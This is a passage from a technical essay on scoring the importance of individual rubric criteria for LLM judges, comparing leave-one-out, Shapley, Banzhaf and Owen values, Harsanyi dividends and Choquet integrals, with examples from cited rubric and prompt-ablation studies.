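| R5 (correct) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Catch credit | 1.50 | 0.83 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Unique catches | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| False-fail blame | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The credits add up to the three flawed answers the rubric catches, and the blame adds up to the one correct answer it fails. Two flawed answers fail criterion 1 and two fail criterion 2, so counting failures would make these criteria look equally useful. But deleting criterion 1 lets the flawed answer R1 pass, while deleting criterion 2 changes no verdict. Without criterion 4, the rubric still catches all three flawed answers and passes the correct answer R4, so deleting that criterion improves the rubric.

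Leave-one-out measures a criterion's unique catches here. Removing a criterion changes the verdict on a flawed answer only if the answer fails no other criterion, so the number of catches falls by the number of unique catches. In the running example, the unique catches are 0, 0 and 20, the same as the leave-one-out scores.

Leave-one-out and Shapley importance come from the same table of stored verdicts. For each flawed answer, a program counts the criteria the answer failed and splits the credit equally among them. If the answer failed only one, the program also records a unique catch for that criterion. The method assumes that the judge's verdict on one criterion doesn't depend on which other criteria are in the prompt.

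If $v$ is the number of correct verdicts instead of the number of catches, the Shapley value equals catch credit minus blame, by additivity. For criterion 4 that is $0.33-1=-0.67$. Its leave-one-out importance is −1, because removing it corrects one verdict without making any other wrong.

These totals can show where a rubric goes wrong. Asgari and colleagues calculated them for 36 correct and 72 flawed reports on 12 simulated cloud systems. The 72 criteria in their hand-written rubrics shared credit for catching 60 flawed reports and blame for failing 1 correct report. The 92 criteria in the machine-written rubrics shared blame for failing 34 of the 36 correct reports. Each criterion's share of the blame shows which ones caused these failures.

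Verdinelli and Wasserman's complaint that a Shapley value has no plain meaning is also weaker here. A catch credit of 1.5 means that if we added the criteria to the rubric in a random order, this criterion would on average be the first to catch 1.5 flawed answers.

### Computing cost and sampling error

Computing the formula takes one pass over the table, so the work is proportional to the number of answers times the number of criteria. A general Shapley calculation needs $v(S)$ for all $2^n$ subsets of $n$ criteria.

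Han, Wooldridge and colleagues (2020), in *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games*, timed two ways of calculating Shapley values in a game about where to open facilities such as hospitals. Each customer uses the best open site, and the value of a set of sites is the total benefit to customers. Calculating the values from every subset took 0.28 seconds for 10 sites, 14 seconds for 15 and 559 seconds for 20. Even if the time only doubled with each extra site, 50 sites would take about 19,000 years. A formula designed for this game took 0.1 seconds for 50 sites.

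Counting catches under the all-must-pass rule is a special case of this game. The criteria are the sites, the flawed answers are the customers, and a criterion is worth 1 to each answer that fails it and 0 to the rest.

When no formula exists, researchers usually estimate Shapley values by sampling. Ghorbani and Zou put the members in a random order, add them one at a time, record how much $v$ rises at each step, and repeat. Each member's estimate is its average rise. For $m$ independent orders, the standard error is the standard deviation of the rise divided by $\sqrt m$, so halving the error takes four times as many orders.

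Sampling is least accurate for redundant criteria. In the running example, C adds 20 in every order, so one order is enough to find its value. A adds either 40 or nothing, with equal probability, so the standard deviation is 20. After 100 orders, the estimate for A still has a standard error of 2. More generally, if $d$ criteria catch exactly the same answers and no other criterion catches them, the standard error as a fraction of the true value is

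$$\sqrt{\frac{d-1}{m}}$$

For seven identical criteria, this is about 24% after 100 orders. Reducing it to 5% takes 2,400 orders.

One common shortcut, used by Ghorbani and Zou, is to stop working through an order once $v$ is close to its value for the full set and count every later member's contribution as zero. *Fast-DataShapley* (2025) explains that this relies on later data points adding less and less. Catch counts follow the same pattern under the all-must-pass rule, but the shortcut can still undervalue a criterion that catches a rare fault. Suppose only one criterion catches a particular answer, and the calculation stops within two catches of the total. In many orders, the calculation will stop before reaching that criterion and count its catch as zero.

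The other shortcut considers only small subsets. *Unsupervised Features Ranking via Coalitional Game Theory for Categorical Data* (Balestra, Huber and colleagues, 2022) uses it alongside random sampling. For a rubric that counts catches, considering only small subsets would overstate the value of redundant criteria, because a small subset is less likely to contain a criterion's duplicate.

The total computation depends mostly on how much each value of $v$ requires. With stored verdicts, even thousands of random orders take little computation. If each value of $v$ requires a training run, 100 orders of the 89 active items in Gaebler and colleagues' reward would take about 8,800 runs without a shortcut, compared with 90 for leave-one-out.

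### Using shared credit to decide what to keep

A large Shapley value doesn't show that a rubric needs a criterion. In one of the simulated systems that Asgari and colleagues used, anyone can read the payroll files in a storage account, and reads aren't logged. They graded nine reports on this system, six of them flawed, against an eight-item rubric that a model had written and then revised after seeing labeled reports. The rubric failed all six flawed reports and none of the correct ones.

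| Criterion | Catch credit | Unique catches |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identifies the exposed payroll files | 0.25 | 0 |
| 2. Places the exposure on the right account | 0.78 | 0 |
| 3. Doesn't treat a harmless public folder as a serious risk | 0 | 0 |
| 4. Doesn't claim that the backups are exposed | 0.78 | 0 |
| 5. Reports that logging is off | 1.00 | 1 |
| 6. Mentions every other real weakness | 1.20 | 1 |
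| 7. Doesn't overstate the impact | 0.70 | 0 |
| 8. Contains nothing fabricated | 1.28 | 0 |

Criterion 8 has the most credit, but a developer could delete it and still catch every flawed report it catches, because each of those reports also fails another criterion. Criterion 5 has less credit, but without it a flawed report would pass. Each deletion also changes the scores of the remaining criteria. For example, one report that overstates the impact fails only criteria 7 and 8, so deleting criterion 8 would leave criterion 7 as the only one that catches it. Asgari and colleagues therefore advise developers to recalculate both measures after every change.

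Still, credit is useful for choosing which criteria to keep. The three with the most credit (5, 6 and 8) together catch all six flawed reports. Keeping only the criteria with a leave-one-out importance above zero would leave 5 and 6, which together catch three.

This doesn't always work. Suppose C in the running example catches 15 answers instead of 20. The Shapley values are then 20, 20 and 15. Keeping the top two criteria means keeping A and B, which together catch 40 answers, although A and C would catch 55. Zheng and Raskutti point out that a Shapley ranking can't be relied on to find the best subset. Leave-one-out does better here because it ranks C first and ties A with B, and C catches 55 answers with either of them. But if only one criterion can be kept, leave-one-out selects C, which catches 15, while the Shapley value selects A or B, each of which catches 40.

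Balestra and colleagues address this problem by penalizing redundancy. They study unlabeled datasets, and their value function measures how strongly a set of features is correlated. In one illustration, the three features with the highest Shapley values all came from the same correlated group. Their algorithm first picks the feature with the highest value, then lowers the score of each remaining feature according to its correlation with those already picked. Their value function makes the problem worse than it would be for catches, because it gives credit for correlation itself. But the C example shows that the problem also exists when $v$ counts catches.

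A criterion that scores zero on one set of reports could still be important for others. In the storage example, criterion 3 gets no credit because none of the nine reports makes the mistake it covers.

Catch credit helps explain a leave-one-out score of zero. Criteria 3 and 8 both score zero because neither has a unique catch. Criterion 8 still earns credit because it shares its catches with other criteria, while criterion 3 earns none because it caught nothing in this sample. Based on these reports, a developer could safely remove criterion 8, but would need more examples before deciding about criterion 3.

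### What happens when someone copies a criterion

Each additional copy of a criterion reduces the credit that every copy receives. Suppose a rubric contains seven identical criteria that catch the same 40 answers, and another criterion, C, that catches 20 different ones. Each of the seven gets a Shapley value of about 5.7, and C gets 20. Someone reading the scores one by one might conclude that the repeated theme is minor, although it accounts for two-thirds of the catches. Verdinelli and Wasserman found the same dilution with identical features.

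Adding the seven values gives 40, the right total for the theme. But this works only if no other criterion catches the same answers. If one does, copying also transfers credit from that criterion to the theme. Suppose B is a separately written criterion that catches the same 40 answers as A, and someone adds more copies of A:

| Copies of A, including the original | Shapley total for A's copies | Shapley value of B | Banzhaf total for A's copies |
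|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 26.7 | 13.3 | 20 |
| 3 | 30 | 10 | 15 |
| 10 | 36.4 | 3.6 | 0.4 |

Han and colleagues prove that this happens whenever additions have diminishing returns and a copy adds nothing to a set that already contains the original. As the number of copies grows, their Shapley total rises toward what the original is worth alone, which is 40 here. Han and colleagues are concerned with markets for training data, where a seller could earn more by offering the same data under several names. A rubric might have a similar problem if a developer compares two authors by adding up the credit for their criteria, because the author who writes the same requirement in more ways would appear to contribute more.

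The last column of the table uses the Banzhaf value, which averages what a criterion adds to each subset of the other criteria, giving every subset equal weight. One extra copy of A leaves the Banzhaf total unchanged, and more copies reduce it toward zero. The Banzhaf value doesn't satisfy efficiency, so a developer can't use it to divide up a rubric's catches. With ten copies of A plus B, the eleven values add up to 0.43, although the criteria together catch 40 answers.

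Leave-one-out doesn't reward copying either, but if someone duplicates C, C's leave-one-out importance falls from 20 to 0. The Shapley values of C and its copy still add up to 20, because no other criterion catches the answers they catch.

No measure that satisfies both efficiency and symmetry can prevent copies from gaining credit. With two copies of A and one B, the three criteria are interchangeable, so symmetry requires equal scores and efficiency requires them to add up to 40. Each criterion therefore gets 13.3, and the copies of A get 26.7 between them.

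Zheng, Chang and colleagues drop the symmetry requirement in *Towards Data Valuation via Asymmetric Data Shapley* (2024). They object that if someone duplicates an entire dataset, the Shapley value assigns half of the total to the duplicate, which contains no new information. In their alternative, the user sorts the data into ordered groups, such as originals first and copies second. The calculation averages only over orders in which all members of an earlier group come before those of a later one. The values still add up to the total, and each group gets exactly what it adds to the groups before it.

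If A and C come first in the running example and B comes second, A gets 40, C gets 20 and B gets 0. B's score equals its leave-one-out importance, as is always true for a criterion alone in the last group. This method suits a rubric that has grown in stages. For example, a developer could put the human-written criteria first to find out what the machine-written ones add. But if someone wrote A and B at the same time, there is no reason to put either first, and the order decides which one gets all 40 catches.

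## The case for interactions and groups: no single score describes overlap

Criterion A in the running example scores 0 under leave-one-out, 20 under the Shapley value, and 40 if a developer puts it ahead of B in a fixed order. The scores differ only in how they credit A for the 40 answers that both A and B catch. Interaction and group measures quantify this overlap directly, so nobody has to decide how to divide it between the two criteria. The mathematics of these measures also shows exactly why leave-one-out and Shapley values differ.

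### Splitting the value function into dividends

Any value function is a sum of separate contributions, one from each subset of the criteria. Game theorists call these contributions Harsanyi dividends, after the economist John Harsanyi. The dividend of a subset, $m(S)$, is what its members produce together beyond what its smaller subsets already account for. Deng, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions*, give the formula:

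$$m(S)=\sum_{T\subseteq S}(-1)^{|S|-|T|}\,v(T)$$

For a single criterion, this is what it adds to the empty rubric. For a pair, it is the interaction $I(A,B)$ defined earlier. In the running example:

| Subset | $v$ | $m$ |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 40 |
| B | 40 | 40 |
| C | 20 | 20 |
| A, B | 40 | −40 |
| A, C | 60 | 0 |
| B, C | 60 | 0 |
| A, B, C | 60 | 0 |

We recover $v$ for any set of criteria by adding the dividends of all the subsets inside it. For the full rubric, the sum is $40+40+20-40=60$. *HarsanyiNet* (2023) describes each dividend as an AND relationship, because it counts only when every member of its subset is present.

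### Why leave-one-out and Shapley values differ

Removing criterion $i$ cancels every dividend whose subset contains $i$ and leaves the others unchanged. Leave-one-out importance is therefore

$$\mathrm{LOO}_i=\sum_{S\ni i}m(S)$$

For the Shapley value, we add the criteria in a random order. The dividend of $S$ appears when the last member of $S$ arrives, and each member is equally likely to be last. On average, each member therefore gets an equal share:

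$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\ni i}\frac{m(S)}{|S|}$$

Subtracting one from the other gives

$$\phi_i-\mathrm{LOO}_i=-\sum_{S\ni i}\Bigl(1-\frac{1}{|S|}\Bigr)m(S)$$

A negative dividend makes leave-one-out lower than the Shapley value, and a positive one makes it higher. For A, leave-one-out gives $40-40=0$ and the Shapley value is $40-20=20$. When the rubric allows one failed criterion, the only dividend is $+40$ for A and B together, so leave-one-out gives each of them 40 and the Shapley value gives each 20.

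Deng and colleagues prove both identities for methods that explain a neural network's output, where "leaving one out" means blanking out one input, such as a pixel. In their example, a network scores how strongly a picture suggests a study room. A book adds 3 points by itself, and a desk, lamp and book together add another 2. Leave-one-out gives the book 5 and the desk and lamp 2 each, for a total of 9, although the picture scores 5. The Shapley value gives the book 3⅔ and the others ⅔ each. Deng and colleagues prefer the Shapley value here because they think a fair method should allocate each joint effect exactly once. This requirement restates the efficiency axiom, so it won't persuade Verdinelli and Wasserman.

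Group removal follows the same pattern. Removing a group $G$ cancels every dividend that involves at least one of its members:

$$v(N)-v(N\setminus G)=\sum_{S\cap G\neq\varnothing}m(S)$$

For A and B, this is $40+40-40=40$.

### Reading the signs

A negative dividend indicates overlap only for a pair of criteria that each help. Suppose three criteria catch the same 40 answers. Each criterion has a dividend of 40, each pair has −40, and the three together have +40. The last dividend is positive because it corrects for subtracting the same overlap too many times, not because the three criteria need one another. The identities still hold, giving each criterion a leave-one-out score of $40-80+40=0$ and a Shapley value of $40-40+13.3=13.3$.

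The dividend's sign also reverses when criteria share mistakes. Let $v$ count correct verdicts, and suppose A and B wrongly fail the same 10 correct answers. Either criterion alone lowers $v$ by 10, and so do both together, so their dividend is +10. Leave-one-out is 0 for each, while the Shapley value is −5. If A and B also catch the same 10 flawed answers, the two dividends cancel, and all the measures are zero even though A and B are exact copies. A developer should therefore calculate dividends separately for catches and false fails. The dividend is also positive for two positively correlated criteria if $v$ is the variance in reward between answers.

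### Interactions in a larger rubric

The dividend of a pair shows how two criteria overlap when no others are present. Their interaction inside a larger rubric may be different. For any set $S$ of other criteria, it is

$$\Delta_{AB}(S)=v(S\cup\{A,B\})-v(S\cup\{A\})-v(S\cup\{B\})+v(S)$$

The Shapley interaction index averages this over all such sets:

$$I_{AB}=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{A,B\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-2)!}{(n-1)!}\,\Delta_{AB}(S)=\sum_{S\ni A,B}\frac{m(S)}{|S|-1}$$

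*Can We Faithfully Represent Masked States to Compute Shapley Values* (2021) notes that Harsanyi dividends can serve as building blocks for existing interaction measures, and the second sum shows how this works here. In the running example, the index for A and B is −40, the same as their dividend. It changes when there are more copies. Suppose several identical criteria catch the same 40 answers:

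| Identical criteria | Interaction of two, with no others present | Shapley interaction index | Interaction of two, with all others present |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −40 | −40 | −40 |
| 3 | −40 | −20 | 0 |
| 7 | −40 | −6.7 | 0 |

Copies dilute the index just as they dilute Shapley values, so someone who looked only for strongly negative indices could miss a theme that appears seven times in a rubric.

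The last column gives the interaction that matters for deletion. The loss from removing two criteria together is the sum of their leave-one-out scores minus this interaction. With two copies, the loss is $0+0+40=40$. With three or more, it is zero because another copy remains.

### Values for groups

If a developer knows which criteria belong together, the Owen value can use that grouping. It averages each criterion's marginal contribution over random orders in which the members of each group arrive one after another. Each dividend is therefore split equally between the groups it involves, and each group's share is split equally between the members it involves.

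Grouping criteria by author prevents an author from gaining credit by repeating a criterion. With ten copies of A from one author and B from another, ordinary Shapley values divide the 40 catches 36.4 to 3.6. If each author's criteria form one group, the Owen value gives each author 20, so each copy of A gets 2. The scores still add up to 40, as efficiency requires. The Owen value gives up full symmetry, because each copy of A scores lower than B even though they make the same catches.

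### Grabisch's students

Decision theorists have a similar problem when they combine scores on several criteria. In *The application of fuzzy integrals in Multicriteria Decision Making*, Grabisch considers a school that values science above literature and gives mathematics, physics and literature weights of 3, 3 and 2. Students who are good at mathematics are usually good at physics, so the weighted average rewards them twice for much the same ability. The school would also prefer students without a serious weakness.

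Grabisch replaces the three weights with a capacity, which gives a weight to every subset of the subjects. The empty set has a weight of 0, the full set has a weight of 1, and adding a subject never lowers the weight. A capacity is therefore a value function that someone chooses. In this example, mathematics and physics each have a weight of 0.45, but together they have only 0.5. Literature has a weight of 0.3, and literature with either mathematics or physics has 0.9, which is more than the sum of their separate weights.

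The Choquet integral uses these weights to calculate an overall mark. It starts with the student's lowest mark, then multiplies each further rise by the weight of the subjects whose marks reach that level. The first student below has at least 10 in everything, at least 16 in both sciences, and 18 in mathematics alone, so the overall mark is

$$10\times 1+(16-10)\times 0.5+(18-16)\times 0.45=13.9$$

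| Student | Mathematics | Physics | Literature | Weighted average | Choquet integral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 16 | 10 | 15.25 | 13.9 |
| 2 | 10 | 12 | 18 | 12.75 | 13.6 |
| 3 | 14 | 15 | 15 | 14.62 | 14.9 |

The weighted average puts student 1 first. The Choquet integral puts student 3 first, as the school wanted.

The same capacity shows how much the importance measures can disagree:

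| | Mathematics | Physics | Literature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight alone | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Shapley value | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.42 |

Literature has the lowest weight on its own but the highest leave-one-out and Shapley scores. None of these rows shows that mathematics and physics overlap, but the interaction indices do. The index is −0.45 for mathematics with physics and +0.10 for literature with either science.

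Grabisch and Labreuche (2004), in *Fuzzy measures and integrals in MCDA*, show that changing the weights in a weighted sum can't always solve the problem. A university director grades applicants in mathematics, statistics and languages. For an applicant with 16 in mathematics, the director prefers 11 in statistics and 9 in languages to 13 and 7. For an applicant with 6 in mathematics, the director prefers 13 and 7. In a weighted sum, the first preference requires a higher weight for languages than for statistics, and the second requires the reverse. A Choquet integral can satisfy both. One that does uses Grabisch's capacity, with statistics in place of physics and the joint weight of statistics and languages lowered to 0.8. The first pair then score 12.25 and 11.35, and the second pair 9.3 and 9.5. Marichal, in *Aggregation of interacting criteria by means of the discrete Choquet integral*,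 proves that under fairly natural conditions this integral is a suitable extension of the weighted average to interacting criteria.

For yes-or-no criteria, the Choquet integral is the weight of the set of criteria that an answer satisfies. Weighting sets in this way could keep the bicarbonate rubric from penalizing a missing calculation twice. Its two calculation criteria are worth 1.0 and 0.7 points. If satisfying both were worth 1.0 in total, the maximum would fall from 5.3 to 4.6, and the answer without a calculation would score 3.6/4.6, or about 0.78, instead of 0.68.

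Here the developer chooses the interaction because a single omission seems to deserve only one penalty. The developer may make that choice because the criteria are correlated, but correlation doesn't create an interaction in the score.

### Five parts of an agent's prompt

Studies of prompts have measured interactions more thoroughly than studies of rubrics. Liu (2026), in *More Is Not Always Better*, tested five components that developers add to make a language model work as an agent: planning, tool use, memory, structured reasoning and reflection on its own work. Liu ran all 32 combinations on 100 questions from HotpotQA, which require the model to combine several facts. The score, which measured word overlap with the correct answer, was 0.047 with no components and 0.210 with all five for the main model, Llama-3.1-8B.

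Liu calculated exact Shapley values from these scores. The same scores give the other two columns:

| Component | Gain when added alone | Leave-one-out | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | 0.237 | 0.183 | 0.177 |
| Structured reasoning | 0.052 | 0.068 | 0.028 |
| Reflection | 0.003 | 0.000 | 0.004 |
| Memory | 0.028 | −0.044 | −0.016 |
| Planning | −0.037 | −0.003 | −0.029 |

Memory looks useful alone but harmful in the full set. Planning does the most harm alone, yet removing it from the full set makes almost no difference. Reflection's values are close to zero in every column, but adding reflection to tool use lowered the score by 0.072, while adding it to planning, tool use and structured reasoning raised the score by 0.107. An average near zero can therefore result from large effects in opposite directions.

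However, some of these effects were probably noise. When Liu repeated several combinations with ten random seeds, adding reflection to tool use still lowered the score, by 0.040 on average. But the gain of 0.107 became a loss of 0.011.

Liu also tested for diminishing returns, meaning that a component never adds more to a larger set than to a smaller set inside it. The scores violated this condition in 183 of 325 comparisons (56%). The confidence interval runs from 43% to 66%, so Liu doesn't claim that the rate differs from chance. Liu puts more weight on a ratio of gains, which should be at least 1 under diminishing returns but had a median of 0.52. But random gains and losses around zero would also give a median below 1.

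The largest interaction Liu reports is a dividend of +0.175 for tool use, structured reasoning and reflection together. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.004 to 0.352, and Liu calls the result exploratory. The dividend combines eight scores. Liu reports ten-seed averages for four of them, and using those averages lowers the dividend to about 0.09.

When Liu left out one combination at a time and predicted its score from the others, a model that gave each component a fixed effect explained 87% of the variance, while one that also included every pair explained 75%. Liu concludes that the components' effects are mostly additive. But tool use alone accounts for about 86% of the variance in the 32 scores, partly because its instructions also tell the language model how to submit an answer. The good fit is therefore weak evidence about whether the other four components interact.

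Liu also argues that adding one component at a time is an unreliable way to find the best set, but Liu's results contradict the example given. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Liu says this search stops at tool use, with an accuracy of 0.22. It would then miss the best combination, which adds structured reasoning and reflection and scores 0.43. But tool use with reflection scores 0.33, so the search would continue past tool use and could then reach the best combination by adding structured reasoning.

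### Examples that mislead in the same way

Lauziere, Daugherty and Kushner (2026), in *A Regression Framework for Understanding Prompt Component Impact on LLM Performance*, used a much simpler task with far more combinations. They asked two models, Mistral-7B and GPT-OSS-20B, to complete "3+2=". The prompt could include one of seven short instructions and any combination of ten worked examples, five of which were wrong. This gave 8,192 prompts. The score was based on the probability of the answer "5".

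A regression with a fixed effect for each component explained 72% of the variation for Mistral and 76% for GPT-OSS. Its coefficients correlated with the Shapley values at 0.97 and 0.997, respectively. Lauziere and colleagues take this as validation of the regression, but some agreement was expected because they tested every combination. The coefficient of a worked example is then its Banzhaf value, which averages the same contributions as the Shapley value with different weights.

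They then allowed interactions among up to four examples, which gave a model with 393 parameters. With a penalty that set many of these to zero, the explained variation rose to 85% for Mistral and 80% for GPT-OSS. Interactions were detectable in both models but mattered more for Mistral.

In a separate selection procedure, most of the chosen interactions between two wrong examples were positive (11 of 14 for Mistral and 7 of 9 for GPT-OSS). A positive interaction here means that the second wrong example does less damage once the first is present, not that the pair is helpful. The two harmful examples overlap, like two criteria that wrongly fail the same answers.

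### Testing both ends of the Shapley average

Testing every combination usually takes too many runs. In *Which Mathematical Context Supports Target-Aligned Conjecture Generation?*, LaHue, Burr and colleagues (2026) tested six components in only 13 conditions. They gave a model the background to a theorem, with the theorem itself removed, and asked it to conjecture the result. The conditions were the full background, the background with each component removed in turn, and each component alone. Across 61 theorems, a judge scored how closely the conjecture matched the real theorem, from 0 to 1.

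| Part of the background | Score with this part alone | Loss when removed |
|---|---|---|
| Local mathematical objects | 0.457 | 0.031 |
| Definitions and notation | 0.397 | 0.034 |
| Ambient setting | 0.348 | 0.025 |
| Structural constraints | 0.348 | 0.087 |
| Auxiliary objects | 0.270 | 0.028 |
| Generalization directions | 0.266 | −0.034 |

The full background scored 0.607. The mathematical objects were the most useful part on their own, but removing the constraints caused the largest loss. LaHue and colleagues conclude that no single ranking can represent importance. They suggest that the objects indicate what a conjecture should be about, and the constraints help choose between possible claims. This explanation is plausible, but the loss from removing the constraints was not quite significant after correction for multiple tests ($p=0.055$). They also generated only one conjecture per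 theorem in each condition, so they couldn't measure how much repeated attempts vary.

These two tests correspond to the first and last positions in the Shapley average. If $v$ has diminishing returns, the Shapley value must lie between them. If criteria interact only in pairs, it is exactly halfway:

$$\phi_i=\tfrac12\Bigl(\bigl[v(\{i\})-v(\varnothing)\bigr]+\mathrm{LOO}_i\Bigr)$$

This holds because a criterion gets none of its pair dividends when it is added first, all of them when it is added last, and half of them under the Shapley value. In the running example, A gets $(40+0)/2=20$. In Liu's data, the midpoints are 0.210, 0.060, 0.002, −0.008 and −0.020. They rank the components in the same order as the exact Shapley values but use 12 combinations instead of 32. Their sizes are less accurate. For example, the midpoint for structured reasoning is about twice its Shapley value.

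The calculation also requires a score with no components, which LaHue and colleagues did not measure. For $n$ criteria, the full design requires $2n+2$ evaluations, or 180 for the 89 active items in Gaebler and colleagues' reward. The midpoint is least accurate for heavily repeated criteria. If seven identical criteria catch the same 40 answers, each has a midpoint of 20 but a Shapley value of 5.7.

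### Too many terms, and too much noise

A full set of dividends has one number for every non-empty subset of criteria, so ten criteria have 1,023 and 89 have about $6\times10^{26}$. Grabisch acknowledges that capacities have the same problem of exponential growth. Fitting a capacity for $n$ criteria takes at least $n!/[(n/2)!]^2$ graded examples, which is 252 for ten criteria and 184,756 for twenty.

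One common remedy is to ignore interactions above a certain size. Decision theorists call a capacity $k$-additive if it has no dividends for subsets larger than $k$, and Marichal, in *k-intolerant capacities and Choquet integrals*, explains that the idea arose mainly to reduce computational complexity. With only single and pair dividends, 89 criteria need 4,005 numbers. But heavily overlapping criteria have large dividends at every size. If seven identical criteria catch the same 40 answers, the single and pair dividends add up to $280-840=-560$ instead of 40. Fitting a pairwise model would avoid this, but its numbers would no longer be the true dividends.

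Sampling error also grows with the size of the subset. A dividend for $k$ criteria combines $2^k$ values of $v$. If the errors in these values are independent and each value has a standard error of $\sigma$, the standard error of the dividend is $2^{k/2}\sigma$. That is about $2.8\sigma$ for three criteria and $5.7\sigma$ for five, compared with $1.4\sigma$ for leave-one-out. Testing every combination on the same answers can reduce this error, but Liu's wide interval for three components shows that the error can remain large.

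These problems are much smaller when a rubric uses the all-must-pass rule and a developer has stored the verdicts. The dividend of any subset is then the number of flawed answers that fail every criterion in it, counted as positive for subsets of odd size and negative for subsets of even size. The developer can tabulate the shared catches for every pair of criteria without any more grading.

Even an accurate dividend may apply to only one kind of answer. *As simple as possible but not simpler in Multiple Criteria Decision Aiding* (2019) describes a dean who treats mathematics and physics as redundant for marks below 25 and as complementary for marks above 25. An ordinary Choquet integral uses the same capacity at every level, so the paper's method lets the capacity change with the marks. Two rubric criteria might overlap on poor answers but identify different faults in good ones.

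### Who chooses the groups

Grouping criteria reduces the number of terms, but someone has to choose the groups. Grabisch describes a color printing study that used factor analysis, which looks for common patterns in scores, to reduce 15 criteria to three groups. The researchers then applied the Choquet integral within and between the groups. Factor analysis groups criteria whose scores vary together, but such criteria may still catch different faults. For a rubric that rejects faulty answers, it is more direct to group criteria that catch the same faulty answers.

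A developer can also group criteria by subject or author, and the choice affects the result. In the example with two authors, the Owen value gave each of them 20, no matter how many copies of A the first author wrote. If that author submitted A and one copy under different names, there would be three groups, and the author's total would rise to 26.7, the same as under the ordinary Shapley value.

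## Whether the judge reads criteria separately or together

A developer can remove a criterion by grading every answer against the full rubric, storing the verdicts in a table and deleting that criterion's column. Alternatively, the developer can delete the criterion from the judge's prompt and grade every answer again. If the judge's verdict on one criterion never depends on the others, both methods give the same $v(S)$, and the table is enough to compute every importance measure. Otherwise, scores from the table may not predict the scores the judge would give with the shortened prompt.

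*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) distinguishes two ways of getting a verdict on each criterion. A per-criterion judge receives one criterion in each call, so the others can't influence it. A whole-rubric judge reads all the criteria in one call and returns a verdict on each. Other judges, including the one in the RubricForge ablation, read all the criteria but return a single verdict.

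### How much the other criteria change a verdict

The Shapley formula for all-must-pass rubrics assumes that verdicts don't depend on each other, but Asgari and colleagues' judge reads the whole checklist in one call. They tested the assumption with nested rubrics, where a short list is the first few checks of a longer one. Placing the same check in a shorter or longer list changed 2.1 to 3.5% of the judge's answers. Running an identical rubric twice changed 0 to 3.2%, so list length added little to the judge's ordinary randomness.

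They also used stored answers to predict how several revised rubrics would perform, then graded with those rubrics from scratch. The results were within 4.2 points of the predictions on every measure. This is good evidence that such predictions work for narrow yes-or-no questions, such as whether a report names the right storage account. Answers to vaguer criteria could depend more on the other criteria in the rubric, and all the judges were Claude models.

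Comparisons of separate and joint calls have had more mixed results. In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) tested twelve judges on 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages. Human annotators had already chosen the better answer, or a tie, on each of five criteria. Using a separate call for each criterion lowered agreement with the annotators by 0.2 points on average when the judges gave only verdicts, and by 3.0 points when they also had to write a rationale before each verdict.

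The 0.2-point difference doesn't show that the verdicts stayed the same. A judge could change a fifth of its verdicts, half for the better and half for the worse, and agree with the annotators as often as before. Similarly, *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) found that when judges compared answers on five criteria, scoring the criteria one at a time changed the scores dramatically but largely preserved the ranking of the models that wrote the answers.

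Joint calls may cause the most trouble when criteria disagree about an answer. *Multi-Crit* (2025) tested four judges that read both images and text, and found that judging all criteria together generally made them less sensitive to trade-offs, where one answer is better on one criterion and worse on another, though the effect varied between models. Under all-must-pass, leave-one-out importance depends on such disagreements because it counts unique catches. If a joint call pulls the verdicts toward each other, unique catches disappear and criteria look more redundant than they would in separate calls.

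### Standards the judge applies anyway

When the judge returns only one verdict, there are no separate scores for each criterion, so the developer has to remove a criterion by changing the prompt. The judge may still apply it even though the prompt no longer mentions it. Asgari and colleagues measured the extreme case by removing every criterion and asking only whether the answer was acceptable. One of their datasets was RAGTruth, a collection of news summaries and answers to questions in which human annotators marked hallucinations, meaning claims that the source doesn't support.

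| Checks in the prompt | Faithful responses passed | Hallucinated responses caught |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.6% | 88.1% |
| 3 | 77.5% | 92.5% |
| 6 | 55.6% | 96.2% |
| 10 | 41.2% | 95.0% |

The judge caught 88.1% of the hallucinated responses when it had no criteria. Giving it ten checks raised this by about 7 points but lowered the pass rate for faithful responses by almost 40 points.

The starting point changes how much credit the Shapley values divide among the ten checks. With stored verdicts, an empty rubric catches nothing, so the values add up to 95.0 points. If we start from what the judge does without criteria, they add up to 6.9 points. The first set of values shows which checks identify the faults, while the second shows what the developer gains by writing the checks down. A check against invented facts could score high on the first measure and near zero on the second.

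Judges don't apply every standard unprompted. Some of the simulated cloud reports that Asgari and colleagues also used left out a finding they should have included. Without criteria, Claude Sonnet passed all of these incomplete reports, Haiku passed 83.3% and Opus passed 75.0%. Deleting a completeness criterion from the prompt could do serious damage here, because the judge's default behavior is a poor substitute for it.

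The judge may also infer a missing criterion from those that remain. If the developer deletes the bicarbonate criterion that requires the right formula, a judge could still penalize a wrong formula under the criterion that asks for the calculation step by step. Regrading after the deletion would then show a smaller loss than predicted in the table. Asgari and colleagues' nested rubrics suggest that this is uncommon with narrow checks, but a judge that gives one overall verdict could do it more easily.

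A leave-one-out score of zero from removing a criterion from the judge's prompt is hard to interpret, because the judge may still penalize the fault that criterion describes. This can happen even if no other criterion covers the fault and the judge follows the rubric. Grading with an empty rubric shows which faults the judge catches without being told to look for them.

### A checklist and a paragraph with the same content

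When Asgari and colleagues combined the ten RAGTruth checks into one paragraph, 75.0% of faithful responses passed, compared with 41.2% under the checklist. Much of the checklist's strictness came from a few checks. A check against conclusions that go beyond what the source directly supports failed 21 or 22 of the 40 faithful answers to questions, and a check against merging passages failed 15 to 17. Answering a question from several passages usually requires light inference, which the human annotators had accepted.

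Asgari and colleagues attribute the gap to the combining rule. Under the all-must-pass rule, one borderline inference fails the whole response, while a judge reading the paragraph can overlook it if everything else is sound. That seems likely, but the judge may also read a long paragraph less literally than a list of questions. Applying a rule that tolerates one or two failed checks to the stored answers could help separate these explanations. If it passes the same responses as the judge did using the paragraph, the combining rule is probably responsible.

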